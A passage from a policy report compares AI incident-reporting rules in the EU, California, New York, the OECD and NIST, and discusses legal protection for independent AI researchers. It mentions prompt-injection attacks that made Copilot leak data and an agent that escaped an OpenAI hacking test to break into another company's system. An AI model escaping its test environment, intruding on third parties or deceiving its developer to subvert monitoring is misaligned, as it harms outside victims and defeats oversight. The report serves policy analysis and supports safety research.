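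*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that until now companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. A bug bounty's scope no longer determines what a company must report. Cursor, for example, considered Mindgard's report about Git out of scope. If criminals had used that flaw against developers after September 11, Cursor would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of finding out. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour period, so a vendor that doesn't read its complaints is taking a legal risk.

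### Catastrophes in California and New York

California's law sets a far higher threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
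- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and Google's earlier bounty rules have a similar exclusion.

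Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent. Members of the public can report too, which gives researchers a channel that no vendor controls. But the office is required to review only the developers' reports, and according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what will happen after any report is made. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the office will publish a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated information from 2027, so a customer is unlikely to learn which product was involved in an incident.

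The Hugging Face breach resembled an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that had evaded control, but it caused no known injuries and no reported damage close to a billion dollars. The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Still, it is debatable whether breaking out of a closed environment deceives anyone, and whether this escape showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

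Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concludes that SB 53 did not apply to the hacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has proposed its own amendment, which would have developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This is close to the vendors' boundary test, except that the boundary belongs to the third party.

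New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four kinds of incident as California law. Developers will have to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having reason to believe it has (New York State Senate's *Section 1422*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

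New York's original definition was broader. Under the earlier New York State Senate text, a "safety incident" needed only to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The definition included some autonomous behaviour by a model and could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face breach. New York repealed that wording before it took effect and adopted California's, which makes compliance easier for developers in both states but means that many near misses will go unreported in both.

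### When the OECD labels a demonstration an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that are not legally binding but influence how governments count AI failures. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble those in the AI Act but don't have to be serious, and they include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

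Leaving out the word "serious" makes the definition easier to apply. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says that one of the main problems with the EU's rules is that seriousness is hard to judge consistently. But the OECD's definitions still require someone to decide whether harm has occurred, and the OECD's own monitor of news reports gets this wrong for some Copilot flaws.

The OECD monitor's entry on CoSnitch, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, labels the attack an incident on the grounds that Varonis's demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". Under the OECD's definition, a pathway to harm is a hazard rather than an incident. Varonis showed what data an attacker could take, but the entry identifies nobody who lost any.

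The monitor treats Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot similarly. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* calls it a "realized" attack that led directly to data theft, although Rehberger was a researcher demonstrating the technique and the entry names no victim. Software generated the reasoning in both entries, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's content as the official view of the OECD or its members. Anyone who uses these labels to count harm should first separate demonstrations from attacks on real victims, because otherwise a product that researchers test often may look more harmful than one that nobody has examined.

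NIST's taxonomy avoids this problem because its categories don't depend on whether anyone came to harm. CoSnitch is a privacy attack whether Varonis or a criminal carries it out. This makes the taxonomy useful to engineers deciding what to defend against, but not to regulators deciding which events must be reported.

### Three events under each set of rules

The table applies the definitions to three events: a data leak that only researchers have demonstrated, a chatbot's false and damaging statement about a real person, and an agent that breaks into another company's system. The table also shows who must be told and how soon.

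| Rules | Leak shown only by researchers | False statement about a person | Agent enters another company's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (obligations mostly postponed) | No report | Only if the system is high-risk and the outcome is on the Act's list: national authority, normally 15 days | Same conditions: national authority, normally 15 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure |
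| AI Act, models with systemic risk | No report | Possibly, if it infringes data protection rights: AI Office, 15 days under the code | Disputed for internal tests, otherwise likely if the breach is serious: AI Office, 5 days under the code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | No report | Possibly, by the maker of the software the agent exploited: national CSIRT and ENISA, 24 hours |
| SB 53, California | No report | No report | Only after catastrophic harm, death or injury, or dangerous deception of the developer: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
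| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | No report | No report | Same conditions as California: Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| OECD definitions | Hazard; no duty | Incident if it caused one of the listed harms; no duty | Incident if it caused harm, otherwise a hazard; no duty |
| NIST taxonomy | Privacy attack; no duty | Not covered without an attacker | Covered only if someone attacked the agent; no duty |

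No law in the table requires anyone to report the demonstrated leak, although it is the event that most vendors would accept, fix and pay for. This makes sense if the laws are meant to alert authorities to damage, since a regulator can do little about a flaw the vendor has already fixed. But authorities must then rely on vendors and researchers to tell them which products were exposed.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority because ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as having murdered two of his children. EU data protection law, which also applies in Norway, protects a fundamental right and requires personal data to be accurate, so a literal reading of the AI Act could make such a statement a serious incident. The AI Office probably doesn't want a report every time a chatbot says something false about somebody.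 The person can also complain to a data protection authority, as Holmen did, or sue for defamation, and neither depends on how the vendor classifies the output. A lawsuit may fail, however. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, about whom ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement case, partly because OpenAI had warned users that its answers could be wrong.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker of exploited software to report a vulnerability that a "malicious actor" has used, but a manufacturer could argue that the Hugging Face breach, carried out by an agent, involved no malicious actor. The duty to report severe incidents fits the case better because it doesn't depend on malice. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's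 systems. The July breach came before the duty to report began, so nobody has had to decide how the Act applies to it. If the agent obtained personal data, the company it broke into might also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours.

### Researchers who test outside the rules

A vendor's definition also affects a researcher's legal risk. Many disclosure policies include a promise not to sue people who follow them. A researcher who tests something the policy excludes, such as bias or jailbreaks, may lose that protection as well as the reward.

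In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. A study of whether a hiring assistant discriminates doesn't obviously fit that definition, because discrimination may not count as a security flaw or vulnerability.

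A federal court ruling gives such researchers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to create fake profiles on job websites to look for discrimination, much like the test with 200 CVs. The court decided that merely breaking a website's terms of service would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The decision doesn't stop a vendor from closing the researchers' accounts or suing for breach of contract.

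In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that these risks discourage independent research, and proposed two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules of vulnerability disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The proposal covered safety and trustworthiness research as well as security research, so protection wouldn't depend on whether the vendor considered the finding a vulnerability. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter supporting the proposal.

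Account bans matter because most leading models run only on the vendor's servers. A researcher who loses access can't finish the test, even if no court would find against them. OpenAI widened its legal protection to include some research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but it remained somewhat unclear which research was protected.

Researchers also sought help under copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The government grants exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Supporters asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation. The office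 recognised the value of the research but concluded that the main obstacles were vendors' terms and account controls, not section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped vendors from banning researchers. The decision left AI researchers without the explicit protection that security researchers have, but it supported Longpre and colleagues' view that much of the problem lies with the vendors.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice have since committed to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing and publishing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These conditions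 concern how a researcher behaves, so testing for bias can qualify as easily as testing for data leaks. But the commitment protects only evaluators who receive this access, so a researcher who has only an ordinary account isn't covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard promise that companies can make to good-faith AI researchers. A company that adopts it treats their testing as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it and waives any terms of service that conflict with it. The promise covers only systems the company owns, so a firm that builds a hiring assistant on another vendor's model can't waive that vendor's rights.

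### The case against broad protection

Vendors have good reasons not to protect everyone who claims to be doing research. Someone seeking help with a weapon and someone testing whether a model would give that help may type the same prompts. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, people with bad intentions would claim it too, and a vendor that waits to see how they use the answers may act too late. This objection is much stronger against a technical safe harbour than against a legal one, because a vendor can suspend a suspicious account immediately and still promise not to sue if its owner turns out to be honest.

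Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Forever Security ran its attack on its own machine, but a researcher who planted an injection on a public website might take over a stranger's assistant. The vendor can't consent on the stranger's behalf, and it can't make illegal output, such as sexual images of children, legal even for research. Any workable protection for researchers has to exclude such conduct, and the more exclusions it contains, the less certain researchers can be that their work is covered.

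Vendors could reduce the risk by approving researchers in advance. This works well for dangerous subjects, where few people need access and a mistake could do serious harm, but badly for criticism. A company could refuse the people most likely to embarrass it, and someone who notices a problem during ordinary use has had no chance to apply. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Independent vetting would stop vendors from choosing their own critics, but it could favour academics over people like Russell, who report what they find without an institution behind them. An appeal would probably help them more, if somebody outside the company hears it.
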